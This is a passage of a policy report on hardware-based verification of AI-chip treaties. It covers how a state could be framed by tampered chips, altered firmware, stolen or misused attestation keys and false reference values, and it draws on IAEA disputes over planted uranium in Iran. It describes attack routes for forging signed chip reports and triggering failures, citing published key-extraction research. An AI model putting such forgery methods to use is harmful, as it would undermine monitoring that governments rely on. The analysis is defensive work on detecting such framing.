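The response could permanently disable the chip. Petrie and Aarne describe capacitors that would burn out the circuits with a surge of voltage, tiny connections throughout the chip that would fuse, and a reactive coating that would destroy parts of it with heat. Any of these would also destroy the keys that authenticated the chip's records, and perhaps the records themselves, which a state could otherwise have used to show that its chips had run nothing forbidden.

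A chip in a tamper-evident enclosure would keep working and sending valid reports after a break-in, and the seal would show the damage until an inspector found it. An insider could still damage a seal to frame the host, which takes even less skill than setting off a sensor. But inspectors could then check the intact chip's firmware, compare its recent reports with earlier ones and review camera footage since the last inspection. If the break-in had changed nothing, the state would have a reasonable defence.

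This design gives a cheating host more time, because the host could open an enclosure and use the chip until the next inspection. Petrie and Aarne acknowledge that some Cold War seals were apparently beatable, but they doubt that a host could beat the seals on a large fraction of a data centre's chips without anyone noticing. They conclude that tamper-evident enclosures are enough for a treaty that only verifies what chips have done. A treaty that also relies on the chips to block forbidden work needs self-disabling chips, since a state that had decided to break the treaty openly would not care about leaving signs of tampering. A verification-only treaty can therefore avoid using a self-disabling mechanism that a framer could trigger.

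Petrie and Aarne also describe a middle option in which the chip derives its signing key from the physical properties of its enclosure. Damage to the enclosure changes those properties, so the chip can no longer produce the key. This design needs no battery and leaves the AI chip unharmed, but the chip's reports still fail, so the design would be as useful to a framer as an enclosure that wipes its keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest elsewhere that each chip could send a frequent "all OK" signal and that someone should investigate when one is missing. The investigation would at least come before any conclusion about who was to blame.

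### Six places to interfere

A framer who cannot get into the data centre might reach the chips before they arrive, or change something that they depend on afterwards.

| Stage | Who has access | Could a framer single out one country? | What might remain to be found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | The designer's engineers, and states that take part in the design | Only with a hidden trigger, or if the country buys its own version | The same flaw in every copy |
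| Fabrication | Factory staff and equipment suppliers | Difficult if buyers receive chips at random | Altered circuits in the silicon |
| Assembly | Firms that fit circuit boards, controllers and enclosures | Yes, if they build to a customer's order | An added or substituted part |
| Shipping | Carriers, warehouse staff and customs officers | Yes, because the destination is known | Damaged packaging or gaps in tracking records |
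| Firmware update | Those who sign updates and those who deliver them | Yes, if they can treat some devices differently | A signed copy of the update, or a record of the delay |
| Reference values | Whoever publishes the file or sets the minimum firmware version | Partly, by chip model or firmware version | Earlier signed copies of the file |

A deliberate design flaw can look like an honest mistake. Aarne and Petrie mention speculation that America's National Security Agency deliberately weakened two encryption standards, and they think a weakness in a physical enclosure would be even harder to spot. In their technical report, they give the example of a state that helps to design an enclosure and leaves it vulnerable to a particular kind of laser. They also warn that a state might build in a way to sabotage AI chips later, using a signal or a timer. Such a flaw could be present in every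 country's chips but triggered in only one country's. If the target bought its own version of a chip, the framer might not need a trigger, because the flaw could be put in that version alone. When Petrie and Aarne wrote in 2025, Chinese companies were using reduced versions of Nvidia's chips that complied with American export controls.

Factories may be better protected. Under Aarne and Petrie's proposals, an attacker would have to compromise several machines without the overseers noticing, interfere with the random assignment of chips to testing centres, and then hope that the final tests missed the altered ones. Aarne and Petrie consider this extremely difficult even for a small number of chips. Finding the alteration afterwards could also be difficult. Baker and colleagues say that checking whether a scan of a chip matches its published design is an unsolved problem. O'Gara and colleagues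 point out that as chips grow more complex, it becomes harder for attackers to find the part they want to alter and for defenders to find hidden changes.

Tampering is simpler during assembly. In 2018 Bloomberg reported that small backdoor chips had been found on Supermicro's server boards, a story that Chen and Oswald describe as widely disproven. Around the same time, researchers at the security company Eclypsium showed that an attacker could alter the firmware of the boards' management controllers without adding a chip. A corrupted version of the firmware stopped the server from starting.

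Tampering aimed at one country is easiest during shipping, which comes after the factory's tests. Aarne and Petrie propose tamper-evident packaging, and suggest that devices could log when they were switched off so that owners would have to explain the gaps. Someone who opened a crate to frame a state would probably leave some sign of it. However, the accused state would need to have recorded the damage on delivery, since it could have caused the same damage itself later.

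The chips receive updates for as long as they are in use. Petrie and Aarne want the guarantee processor to accept an update only if enough of the designated parties have approved it, which would make malicious updates difficult to send. This requirement would not stop someone who controlled the delivery route from holding back a genuine update past the three-month deadline that Petrie and colleagues suggested.

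The reference values may be the weakest point, because changing them requires no contact with the accused state's hardware. Suppose all 10,000 chips in a data centre pass their checks on Monday. That night someone changes the expected measurement for their firmware version, and on Tuesday all 10,000 fail. From the failures alone, the monitoring body could not tell whether someone had changed the reference value or the host had replaced the firmware on every chip.

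A subtler method would be to raise the minimum firmware version. Buhren and Krachenfels explain that AMD's scheme lets anyone checking a chip require a minimum version, which is useful when an older one has a known flaw. If an official raised the minimum before one country had received the update, that country's chips would fail the check while everyone else's passed. The official could call this a routine security measure, and if the official's government was also delaying the update, the target country could do nothing about it.

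This kind of framing would be easy to disprove if someone had kept the records. The signed measurements from Tuesday would match Monday's, and the chips would pass again as soon as the monitoring body restored the old file. The danger is greatest when penalties are automatic or when a single organisation controls both the file and its history.

### How many altered chips would testing catch?

Aarne and Petrie's plan to test one finished device in 1,000 has a 63 per cent chance of catching a batch of 1,000 altered chips, but it does much worse against a small batch. If p is the proportion tested and n is the number of altered chips, the chance of catching at least one is

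1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

assuming that the tests always recognise an altered chip. With five altered chips this gives 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5 per cent. To have an even chance of catching one of the five, the testers would have to examine about 13 per cent of all production. That would be expensive, especially as one of the proposed tests is to check that the self-disabling mechanism works, which could ruin the device.

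Whether five chips would be enough depends on the accusation. An American reporting rule, since withdrawn, applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An Nvidia H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ simple operations a second, so five of them would need more than 300 years to reach that total. A report of such a run from five chips would not be credible if thousands of others around them reported nothing, unless one of the five adds up the results from all the rest.

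Other violations need far less hardware. Aarne and Petrie point out that a few compromised chips are enough to break rules on how a model is used or modified after training, and that stealing a powerful model might take only one. A framer with five altered chips would therefore do better to have them report an unauthorised copy of a model, or the use of a model that had not passed its safety tests. An attestation failure from a single chip would also be believable, but the framer would hardly need to alter the chip at the factory to cause one.

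### What random allocation adds

If chips go to buyers at random, as Aarne and Petrie suggest, and the target buys 20 per cent of the output, each altered chip has a one in five chance of reaching the target.

| Altered chips | Average number that reach the target | Chance that at least one does | Chance that testing catches at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 67% | 0.5% |
| 25 | 5 | 99.6% | 2.5% |
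| 100 | 20 | Over 99.9% | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 200 | Over 99.9% | 63% |

Random allocation makes the framer alter several times as many chips. The framer must alter 25 to get an average of five into the target's data centres, and 44 to be 95 per cent sure of getting at least five there. Even if the framer alters 44, the chance that testing catches one is only about 4 per cent.

It helps more by sending altered chips to the wrong countries. If the framer alters five chips and each has a 20% chance of reaching the target, the chance that all five do is 0.2⁵, or about 1 in 3,000. Any that go elsewhere would raise the same alarm there. Several unconnected countries would then appear to have committed the same violation with chips from the same factory, which would soon come under suspicion.

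The framer can avoid this by making the alteration lie dormant until a signal arrives, but would still have to find out which altered chips the target had received. Aarne and Petrie want a registry of chips and their owners, to help with inspections and to establish who is responsible for a violation. A framer with access to the registry could also use it to find out which devices to activate. They also suggest that chips could verify their own location, and an altered chip might use this feature to detect that it was in the target country and activate without a signal.

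Random allocation also protects less as the target's market share grows. If the target bought 60 per cent of the output instead of 20, all five altered chips would reach it about 8 per cent of the time. Random allocation does not help if the target buys a version made only for its own market, or if the framer intercepts the chips after the buyers have been chosen. It also does not protect against false reference values.

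Even when dormant chips pass the tests, random allocation sends some of them to other countries, where the target could not have tampered with them. In the example with 25 altered chips, about 20 would be abroad. Investigators who suspected the factory could examine chips from the same production batches, and finding the same alteration in other countries would be strong evidence in the target's favour. They could not make this comparison if someone had altered only the target's chips on the way to its data centre.

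## Could stolen or misused keys sign a false report?

Someone who obtained the right key could sign a false report on an ordinary computer, and the signature would be as valid as one from the accused state's own chip. Researchers have extracted such keys from current server processors, and chip manufacturers already hold more powerful ones. A forger would find it harder to make the false report agree with everything else the monitoring body can see, including the messages the real chip keeps sending.

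### What each key can do

| Key or power | What its holder could do | Who has it without stealing it |
|---|---|---|
| Device key | Sign reports in the name of one chip | The manufacturer, if it kept a copy when it made the chip |
| Firmware-signing key | Change what many chips run, and so what they report | The manufacturer |
| Root key | Certify chips that do not exist | The manufacturer |
| Control of revocation | Make honest chips fail their checks | The manufacturer |

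A stolen device key works for only one chip, but it lets the thief claim almost anything about that chip. The thief could create a new attestation key elsewhere, certify it with the stolen device key and sign a report with any measurements. Like a handful of altered chips, one stolen key could support only a small charge, such as holding an unauthorised copy of a model.

A stolen or misused firmware-signing key could affect many chips at once. Nvidia's chips will not run firmware without Nvidia's signature. Gu and colleagues note that Nvidia typically bundles some of this firmware with its driver releases, so data centres replace it routinely. The firmware in a guarantee processor would also work out the verdict. Someone who could sign an update and get it installed might make every chip in a country report a violation on a chosen day, and each chip would sign the false verdict with its own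 genuine key. Investigators would find no copied key, but they could find the altered firmware if the host had kept a copy of every update.

With a root key, a forger could certify chips that don't exist. If a false report comes from registered chips, the accused state can at least let inspectors examine them, but it could not do this for 5,000 invented chips that appeared to belong to a secret data centre. Factory records might show that no such chips left the production line, but the company that kept those records might also hold the root key. The forger would still have to explain why a secret data centre was sending reports to the monitoring body. A leak of reports supposedly intercepted inside the country would be more believable.

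### Powers that need no theft

The manufacturer uses the root key and runs the revocation service in its ordinary business, so neither it nor a government giving it orders would have to steal anything to sign a false report.

Revocation can be targeted quite precisely, because many chips share the upper certificates in Nvidia's chain. Revoking one device's certificate makes only that chip fail, while revoking a chip model's certificate makes every chip of that model fail. If a country had bought its own version of a chip, and that version had its own model certificate, revoking that certificate would affect only that country.

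An outsider could also cause a revocation by publishing a stolen device key. A responsible manufacturer would then have to revoke the key's certificate, and the real chip would start failing its checks. A published attack on a whole generation of chips might force the manufacturer to revoke thousands of certificates, and the countries that still relied on those chips would have the most failed checks to explain.

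However, a revocation is much less incriminating than a forged verdict, because the service that reports revocations signs its responses and the monitoring body can see which certificate was revoked. A treaty could record these cases separately from other attestation failures and require whoever revoked the certificate to justify doing so before the host had to account for the failure. This rule would take little effort and would remove most of what someone could gain by revoking a certificate to frame the host.

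No such rule would help against misuse of the root key. If a report came with valid certificates leading up to Nvidia's root, China could not show from the signatures whether its own chips or someone with the root key had produced it. Nvidia could not prove its innocence either, so a Chinese government that had cheated could dismiss a true alarm as an American forgery. Both countries therefore have reason to want reports that do not depend on Nvidia's root key alone. Baker and colleagues suggest monitoring devices outside the chip, which all parties would vet and which could be fitted to existing hardware. The parties could then share control of the keys.

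### Taking keys from working processors

In October 2025 researchers disclosed that they had obtained attestation keys from current, fully updated Intel server processors, using physical access and equipment costing under $1,000. Earlier research had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) explains that this also undermined reports about Nvidia GPUs, because the researchers could present a report from a GPU in another computer as if it came from their own.

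Intel's reply, *TEE.fail* (2025), repeats that physical attacks of this type are outside the company's threat model. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that AMD plans no fix for its processors, for the same reason. However, according to AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution*, the company released fixes in December 2025 for a different attack that also needed physical access.

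An update could not fix the Intel processors already in use. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them it could not change the memory encryption through microcode, the low-level instructions that a manufacturer can update after sale. *TEE Anchor* (2026) likewise concludes that a fix requires new hardware inside the processor. If guarantee processors had a similar flaw, the parties might have to replace them or rely on other evidence for years.

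An innocent state has some protection because its own guards control access to the building. *TEE Anchor* notes that machines in tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better. But *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) lists several ways around the guards: a rogue technician or contractor, tampering before delivery, and access that the authorities compel. A framer would use the first two routes to damage a chip, too.

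A key thief also benefits from time. The device key stays in the chip's fuses for life, so someone could copy it during delivery and wait years for a useful moment. AMD's server processors limit this danger by using a different signing key for each version of the firmware. In simplified form, the processor starts with a root secret and hashes it repeatedly:

s₂₅₅ = root secret, and sᵢ₋₁ = hash(sᵢ)

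Firmware with security version 5 receives s₅. It can hash s₅ to get s₄, but it cannot reverse the hash to get s₆. If someone steals the key for version 5, AMD can release version 6 and verifiers can require it, which makes the stolen key useless.

This protection fails if the thief gets the root secret. Shen and Qin (2026), in *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, extracted it from the first generation of AMD processors to use the scheme. They needed full control of the host's software, including the ability to replace stored firmware, but no physical access. The root secret let them forge valid reports for any firmware version. Both of their methods permanently changed the chip's fuses, so a forensic examination might find signs of the theft.

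AMD told Shen and Qin that no action was necessary because their attack began with a flaw it had already disclosed. AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader* says that firmware released in 2021 blocks that first step. But Shen and Qin assume the attacker can reinstall older firmware, which an intruder might do through the server's management controller. This matters for framing because the intruder could be in another country.

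### False reports without a stolen key

Several attacks demonstrated in 2026 produced false reports without extracting any key. In *DDRop*, published in September, De Meulemeester and colleagues made an up-to-date Intel system sign a report with a false record of which software had started. They needed control of the machine's software and one brief visit to install a device whose parts cost $159. The device let the memory run at full speed, making it harder to notice than earlier equipment, which had slowed the memory.

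Mior, an attack made public in November, needed no physical access to the server. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that researchers at ETH Zurich used control of an AMD server's start-up firmware and hypervisor, the software that manages its virtual machines, to make a malicious virtual machine produce signed reports describing a harmless one. AMD lists a firmware fix dated 12 August and planned to give server makers a further update in December. Tom's Hardware describes a related attack called Fabricked, which also forged AMD's reports without physical access and succeeded every time.

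These demonstrations made an untrustworthy machine pass as a trustworthy one, because that is what cloud customers fear. A framer would want a harmless job to look like a forbidden one. The same access might allow this, although the published tests did not cover it. The framer would also have less to explain than with a stolen key, because the report would come from the right chip in the right building at the right time.

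### Breaking the code instead

Codebreaking would be more convenient than theft, because the forger could calculate the private key from the public one, which the chip sends out in its certificate, without going near the chip. RSA signatures depend on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its prime factors, and longer numbers are much harder to split. Progress in factoring is therefore an immediate danger only to older RSA keys of 1,024 bits, which the American standards agency NIST has long advised against.

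That progress does not threaten the keys that sign current attestation reports. Shen and Qin say AMD's reports are signed with ECDSA, an elliptic-curve scheme that depends on a different mathematical problem, and Intel and Nvidia also use elliptic-curve signatures. AMD's root key uses RSA, but it is 4,096 bits long. A treaty would still need to exclude 1,024-bit RSA keys from the older equipment around the chips, such as management controllers and update servers. It should also allow for replacing the signature scheme, because a government that secretly learned to break it could forge reports without leaving any sign of a theft.

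### Making a forgery fit

A framer who has copied the device key of one registered chip still needs the current random number to send a false verdict in that chip's name, because the report must include it. The monitoring body sends this number to the data centre as a challenge, so the framer has to read that message on the way or have help inside the data centre or the monitoring body. The framer would not need the number if the treaty let chips raise alarms without first receiving a challenge.

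The reply must also arrive by the expected route, which ordinary secure connections may not guarantee. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) describes research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that use attestation. The protocol checks a server's software but not its location. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented an attacker from diverting the connection to another machine.

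A registry of chips and their sites would catch some forgeries. Chuang and colleagues report that after *TEE.fail*, some services began checking that processors were in secure data centres. They also describe a stricter option of accepting only listed processors. Under a treaty, the parties would question a report from an unlisted chip, or from a listed chip that seemed to have moved, before accusing a state.

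The monitoring body can check location by measuring how quickly a reply arrives. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so the greatest possible distance is

distance = ½ × round-trip time × 200,000 km/s

The time a machine takes to reply limits how far away it can be, so a reply that takes 0.79 milliseconds must have come from within 79 kilometres. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) used 168 measuring points to place a rented GPU within 44 kilometres of its claimed data centre, and ruled out all 11 false locations they tried. With only 30 measuring points in another test, they could not rule out Reykjavik for a machine in Sofia. If the real chip normally answered in under a millisecond, a forger 2,000 kilometres away could not match it, because the signal alone would take 20 milliseconds to travel there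 and back. But a forger could put a computer with the copied key near the data centre. A slow reply also proves little, because network delays could have caused it.

The framer must also deal with the real chip, which still works. It would give an accurate answer to the same challenge unless someone blocked its reply, and its log would contain no record of the forged report. An insider might solve both problems by triggering the chip's tamper response immediately after sending the forgery. The chip could then no longer produce a conflicting report, and the host would appear to have destroyed the evidence. If the host had regularly copied the log to another site, investigators could at least compare the earlier entries.

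### How a copied key comes to light

Checking a signature involves only three inputs:

verify(message, signature, public key) = true or false

The result of a signature check does not depend on where the private key is or how many copies exist. A forgery made with a copied key passes just as a genuine report does, so detecting it requires other evidence. Two large forgeries on the internet were discovered through such evidence, but only after several weeks.

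In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch company that issued certificates for websites, and used its systems to sign at least 531 false ones. According to Fox-IT, the security company that investigated, the break-in began on 17 June and the intruder signed the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it found, but it missed one for Google and did not warn the public. Someone used that certificate to spy on internet users, almost all of them in Iran. On 28 August an Iranian Gmail user reported a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had its own list of the certificate issuers Google really used. Browser makers then stopped trusting DigiNotar, so browsers also rejected genuine certificates on Dutch government websites.

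The second case involved a stolen key. In 2023 a hacking group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558, and links to China, used a Microsoft key to forge the signed tokens that show a user has logged in. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software let the forged tokens open government and business mailboxes too. The US Cyber Safety Review Board found that the group had reached the mail of 22 organisations and more than 500 people. The intrusion had begun by the middle of May, and the State Department noticed unusual activity in its mail logs on 15 June. When the board reported in 2024, Microsoft still did not know how or when the group had obtained the key.

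A treaty crisis might be over in less time than either discovery took, so the monitoring system would need to detect copied keys much faster. One way is to have the chip number its reports. Suppose the real chip has sent report 1,000 and a forger then sends a false report 1,001. When the real chip sends its own report 1,001, the monitoring body has two different, validly signed reports with the same number. Each report could also include a hash of the previous one, so that a forger would need the latest genuine report as well as the key.

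A public log would let the host detect a forgery without waiting for its chip's next report. After DigiNotar, browser makers began requiring companies that issue website certificates to enter them in public logs, where website owners can look for certificates they never requested. A treaty could require the same for chip reports, publishing only their hashes to protect confidential details, and could bar the monitoring body from acting on any unlogged report. A host that found an entry for a report it had not sent could object within minutes. The log could also list every new chip certificate, which would make it harder to use the root key to secretly certify chips that don't exist.

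A chip may also have physical traits that identify it independently of its key. Alpay and Alpay measured how long different parts of a GPU took to reach its memory. The delays formed a pattern that typically varied by only 0.09 clock cycles during six hours at full load. The pattern distinguished two GPUs with 100 per cent accuracy, but these were different models, and they rely on earlier research for the claim that two chips of the same model also differ. Someone who had only copied the key would not know the pattern, but someone who had once had access to the chip might have recorded it, so the monitoring body would need to vary the measurements it asked for.

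Conflicting reports do not show who copied the key. If a state had extracted the key from its own chip, it could respond to a true report of a violation by signing a second report denying the violation, then claim that someone had framed it. The monitoring body therefore could not treat every pair of conflicting reports as proof of innocence. A denial logged before the host knew about the violation report would be more convincing than one logged a week later, although a framer could have caused the delay by cutting the network link. Chips that sent each report by two separate routes would make such a delay harder to cause.

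## What happened when accused states said the evidence was planted?

No state has yet faced an accusation based on data from its own chips, but several have said that someone planted or invented the evidence against them. The closest parallels come from nuclear inspections in Iran. Inspectors rejected a claim of sabotage in one dispute, but in another they largely confirmed that the incriminating traces had an innocent origin.

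### Uranium particles at three sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether states have declared all their nuclear material. Its inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths, and laboratories analyse any uranium particles the cloths pick up. About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enriched uranium contains more of it and depleted uranium less. Another isotope, uranium-236, forms in reactors and hardly exists in nature. The proportions of these isotopes can reveal a lot about where a particle came from, but like the signature on a chip's report, they don't show who was responsible for the particle being there.

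According to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Investigations of Iran's Nuclear Activities*, the dispute began in 2018, after Israel stole documents about Iran's past weapons programme and gave them to the IAEA. That September, Turquzabad, a warehouse district of Tehran, was publicly alleged to be a secret nuclear store. Inspectors took samples there in February 2019. Iran at first refused them access to two other places, Varamin and Marivan, but let them in during August and September 2020.

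| Site | What the particles were | How Iran explained them | The IAEA's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turquzabad | Processed natural uranium, and some enriched uranium | Scrap from a declared plant, then sabotage | Not technically credible |
| Varamin | Processed natural uranium | Possible sabotage, then a sodium sulphate works, then sabotage again | Not technically credible |
| Marivan | Depleted uranium | Another country's mining work in the 1960s and 1970s | Possible |

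The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) gives the agency's reasons. Iran had suggested that a uranium plant at Bandar Abbas sold an old piece of equipment, which ended up as scrap at Turquzabad. Inspectors visited the sites involved, compared samples, and found that the Turquzabad particles lacked impurities common in uranium at Bandar Abbas. At Varamin, neither the samples nor satellite images supported the explanation involving sodium sulphate.

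Another comparison was harder to reconcile with sabotage. Between 1995 and 2000, Iran secretly made uranium metal at the Jabr Ibn Hayan laboratory. Almost all the raw material came from one foreign supplier and had a distinctive proportion of uranium-236, which the export papers recorded. In 2022 Iran dissolved the leftover metal and waste while the IAEA watched. The IAEA later found that some of the Turquzabad particles had the same isotopic signature as the laboratory's uranium.

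The dissolving also revealed that some uranium was missing. The proportion of uranium-236 in the tank was lower than it should have been, so uranium from elsewhere must have mixed with the laboratory's. If the added uranium contained no uranium-236, the calculation is

uranium from the laboratory = total uranium × (measured proportion ÷ original proportion)

To use made-up figures, if the tank held 100 kilograms and the measured proportion was nine-tenths of the original, 90 kilograms came from the laboratory. The IAEA concluded that the real amount was well below what Iran had declared in 2003, and that measurement error could not explain the difference. The material had been under IAEA seal since that declaration, so the agency attributed the shortfall to the declaration itself. Iran disputed this and said repeated checks of the sealed material showed that nothing was missing.

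A saboteur would have needed uranium with the same fingerprint. The foreign supplier might have kept some, so planting was still possible, but uranium from most other places would not have matched. The IAEA acknowledged that it had told Iran about the match only recently and that Iran might need more time to reply. The agency also had no explanation of its own for the particles at Turquzabad that were enriched, some to 18 per cent.

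### The sabotage claim

In March 2022 Iran told the IAEA that it had ruled out every explanation except sabotage. Inspectors had noticed an unusually large number of security cameras at one Turquzabad warehouse, so they asked whether the cameras had filmed anything. Iran said it had installed them only after the publicity of 27 September 2018, too late to record an earlier break-in. The IAEA said public sources, including photographs in the Iranian media, showed the cameras there before that date.

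Iran presented a fuller case on 28 May 2025. It alleged that a secret network of Iranians, some with dual nationality, had worked with citizens of at least three named countries to produce false accusations, and might have contaminated both Turquzabad and Varamin. As evidence, it supplied official documents in Persian, information from Western media and printouts of two emails. Iran offered no evidence of sabotage at Turquzabad, and the IAEA replied that uncorroborated material could not change its assessment. The IAEA added that its conclusions about Varamin did not rest on particles alone.

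Iran's mission in Vienna responded on 3 June with a *Communication from the Permanent Mission of the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). It said its security services had found further clues and would provide more documents. It denied that any photographs in the Iranian media showed the cameras before the publicity, and complained that the IAEA had never shown Iran such pictures. It also objected that the accusations relied on forged documents from Israel, an enemy that had sabotaged Iranian sites and killed Iranian scientists.

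This objection has some force, because a government that can get into a site secretly could plant particles there and then tell inspectors where to look. But the IAEA checked the documents by matching photographs of the sites with satellite images and the surrounding land, and it took its own samples. A saboteur could have prepared for some of these checks, but it would have been much harder to plant particles that matched uranium kept under seal elsewhere since 2003.

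The clearing of the sites also counted against Iran. Satellite images showed people scraping the ground at Turquzabad before the inspectors arrived. At Marivan, demolition began immediately after the IAEA told Iran what it had found at Turquzabad. Iran's Permanent Mission said that the Turquzabad work was a minor alteration at the landlord's request, and that scrap collectors had pulled down the abandoned building at Marivan. Even if both explanations are true, the work may have destroyed evidence that could have helped Iran.

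The IAEA had another reason to distrust Iran. Albright, Burkhard and Stricker (2025), in *Analysis of the IAEA's Comprehensive Iran NPT Safeguards Report May 2025*, point out that Iran had obtained confidential IAEA documents, including questions that inspectors planned to ask. Iran could have used these to prepare a story in advance.

### Why Marivan ended differently

Iran said that another country had operated a mine and chemical laboratory at Marivan and left the depleted uranium behind. According to the Arms Control Association, the IAEA called this "possible" and said in May 2023 that it had no further questions about the uranium there.

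That did not clear the site. The IAEA still believed that Iran had carried out explosive tests there in 2003 as part of work on a nuclear weapon. It also noted that a small neutron source used to start a nuclear explosion can contain depleted uranium. It now explained that "no longer outstanding" had never meant "resolved". The mining explanation accounted for only one piece of the agency's evidence. Similarly, a state might show that a chip's report was false without showing that its data centre had complied with the treaty.

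### The Board's finding and what followed

In June 2025, the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's Board that Iran had repeatedly failed to give technically credible answers and had tried to clean up the sites (*IAEA Director General's Introductory Statement to the Board of Governors*). The IAEA concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear programme until the early 2000s, but the agency had no credible sign that such a programme was still going on.

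On 12 June the Board found that Iran had broken its obligations. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) quotes the finding, which was based on Iran's "many failures" since 2019 to cooperate fully and promptly, so the Board could condemn Iran without ruling separately on who had put uranium at Turquzabad. If an AI treaty also treated non-cooperation as an offence, someone who framed a state might not need to persuade others that the planted evidence was real, as long as the accused state handled the investigation badly enough.

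The Board did not refer Iran to the UN Security Council. Iran International's *Iran announces nuclear countermeasures after IAEA non-compliance resolution* cites diplomats as saying a referral would need a second resolution. Israel attacked Iranian nuclear facilities the day after the non-compliance resolution, and the United States did so on 22 June. On 2 July, Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. Iran and the IAEA agreed in September on how to resume inspections, but Iran ended that agreement in November, on the day the Board adopted another resolution.

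Whether the evidence was planted is still unresolved, and it has become harder to investigate. American and Israeli forces attacked Iran again in February 2026. The IAEA said that in the following months Iran did not engage with it on the unresolved questions about the sites. *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Iran refused in November to discuss a return to monitoring while it faced military threats. Inspectors had visited only the Bushehr power plant since the first attacks. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear* (Murphy, 2026) reports that on 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling".

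### An innocent explanation that largely held up

In 2003 inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium on Iranian centrifuge equipment, which enriches uranium by spinning it as a gas. Iran had not declared any highly enriched uranium. Some of the particles contained about 90 per cent uranium-235. Dawn reported at the time that the enrichment levels might be consistent with an attempt to make weapons-grade uranium, but that contamination was another possibility.

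Iran said that the uranium particles had arrived on second-hand parts from abroad. This defence was awkward because Iran had first described its centrifuge programme as home-grown, and now had to admit buying parts through a secret network. The admission made the explanation somewhat more believable, since Iran was unlikely to volunteer it without a good reason, but the inspectors still needed something to compare the particles with.

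Only the supplier could provide that. In early 2004 the Pakistani scientist Abdul Qadeer Khan admitted selling enrichment equipment to Iran and other countries. Dawn reported in March that the IAEA wanted to take samples at Pakistan's enrichment plants, and quoted a European diplomat as saying that Pakistan "could let Iran off the IAEA hook". Pakistan had little reason to welcome inspectors, because it had its own nuclear weapons to protect and the results might confirm where Iran's centrifuges came from.

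Pakistan eventually sent used centrifuge parts to the IAEA. Goldschmidt (2005), then head of the agency's inspections department, told the Board that they had arrived on 21 May 2005 and that analysis would take about two months. If uranium from the same plants had contaminated both these parts and Iran's, particles on the Pakistani parts should resemble those found in Iran. If Iran had secretly enriched the uranium itself, the particles would probably differ.

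Most of the highly enriched particles matched. In August 2005, the Associated Press' *UN Agency Findings Support Iranian Claims on Uranium* quoted a senior Western diplomat confirming that the traces came from imported equipment. The IAEA's official view was more cautious. In *Introductory Statement by Director General Mohamed ElBaradei to the Board of Governors*, ElBaradei credited Pakistan's active cooperation and said the results tended "on balance" to support Iran's account of most of the highly enriched uranium.

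This did not explain every particle. Nuclear Engineering International reported that the results for low-enriched uranium were less clear. In November, the IAEA (2005) was still looking for the source of those particles and of some highly enriched ones. It had also taken samples in another country where Iran said the parts had once been stored, and the IAEA (2006) was still investigating the following year.

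A separate set of particles came from vacuum equipment that Iran had once kept at Lavisan-Shian, a site it had since bulldozed. Arms Control Wonk (2012) reports that these particles were enriched to 36 and 54 per cent and that Iran again blamed the supplier.

The contamination was an accident, not an attempt to frame Iran, although the United States had used the traces as a central part of its argument that Iran was building a weapon. Iran's explanation of the particles did not excuse its other conduct. Iran had hidden centrifuge work for years, and in September 2005 the Board found it in breach of its obligations.

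Comparing an accused state's chips with others from the same factory would likewise depend on the other owners' consent. Pakistan took more than a year after the first requests to hand over its parts. A training race could end during a delay that long, so an AI treaty would need other owners to promise to cooperate before any dispute began.

### The missing memory at Karaj

In the dispute over Karaj, a workshop that made centrifuge parts, Iran also suspected the monitoring equipment itself. In February 2021 Iran stopped giving inspectors access, but it agreed to let the IAEA's four cameras keep recording. Iran would store the recordings and hand them over if the 2015 nuclear deal came back into force.

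On 23 June an apparent sabotage attack damaged the workshop and its cameras. Masterson (2022), in *Iran, IAEA Resolve Access Dispute*, says Iran blamed Israel, removed all four cameras and did not let the IAEA examine them until 4 September. Inspectors then found that one camera's memory unit was missing. Iran's atomic energy organisation said the attack had destroyed the records. Grossi found the unit's disappearance very strange and kept asking for an explanation.

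Iran also suggested that a foreign power had hacked the cameras and used them in the attack. It cited its investigation of this as a reason to keep inspectors out. Grossi called the idea that the cameras had played a part in sabotage "absurd" and said that nobody could tamper with them. Given past attacks on supposedly secure processors, that assurance was too strong, but Iran published no evidence that anyone had hacked these cameras.

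Meanwhile, the workshop resumed operating without monitoring cameras. Masterson cites a newspaper report that Iran had produced parts for more than 170 advanced centrifuges since August. The United States threatened to call a special meeting of the Board if inspectors did not regain access by the end of the year.

On 15 December, Iran and the IAEA agreed that the agency would install four new cameras, and that Iranian security and judicial officials could first examine a sample camera with the agency's inspectors present. This gave Iran a way to test its suspicion without holding up monitoring indefinitely. The examination could not settle what had happened in June. A clean sample would show that the IAEA's standard design contained no obvious hidden function, but someone could still have altered one of the four cameras at Karaj.

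A treaty could allow the same kind of inspection for a guarantee processor. The accused state could examine an identical device, chosen at random, while the monitoring body kept the disputed one. But Karaj also illustrates the harder problem that an outsider can attack a site where the state is also trying to hide something. Even if Israel damaged the cameras, Iran could have removed the memory unit afterwards, so proof of the sabotage would not have explained the missing recordings.

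### Germ-warfare sites in North Korea

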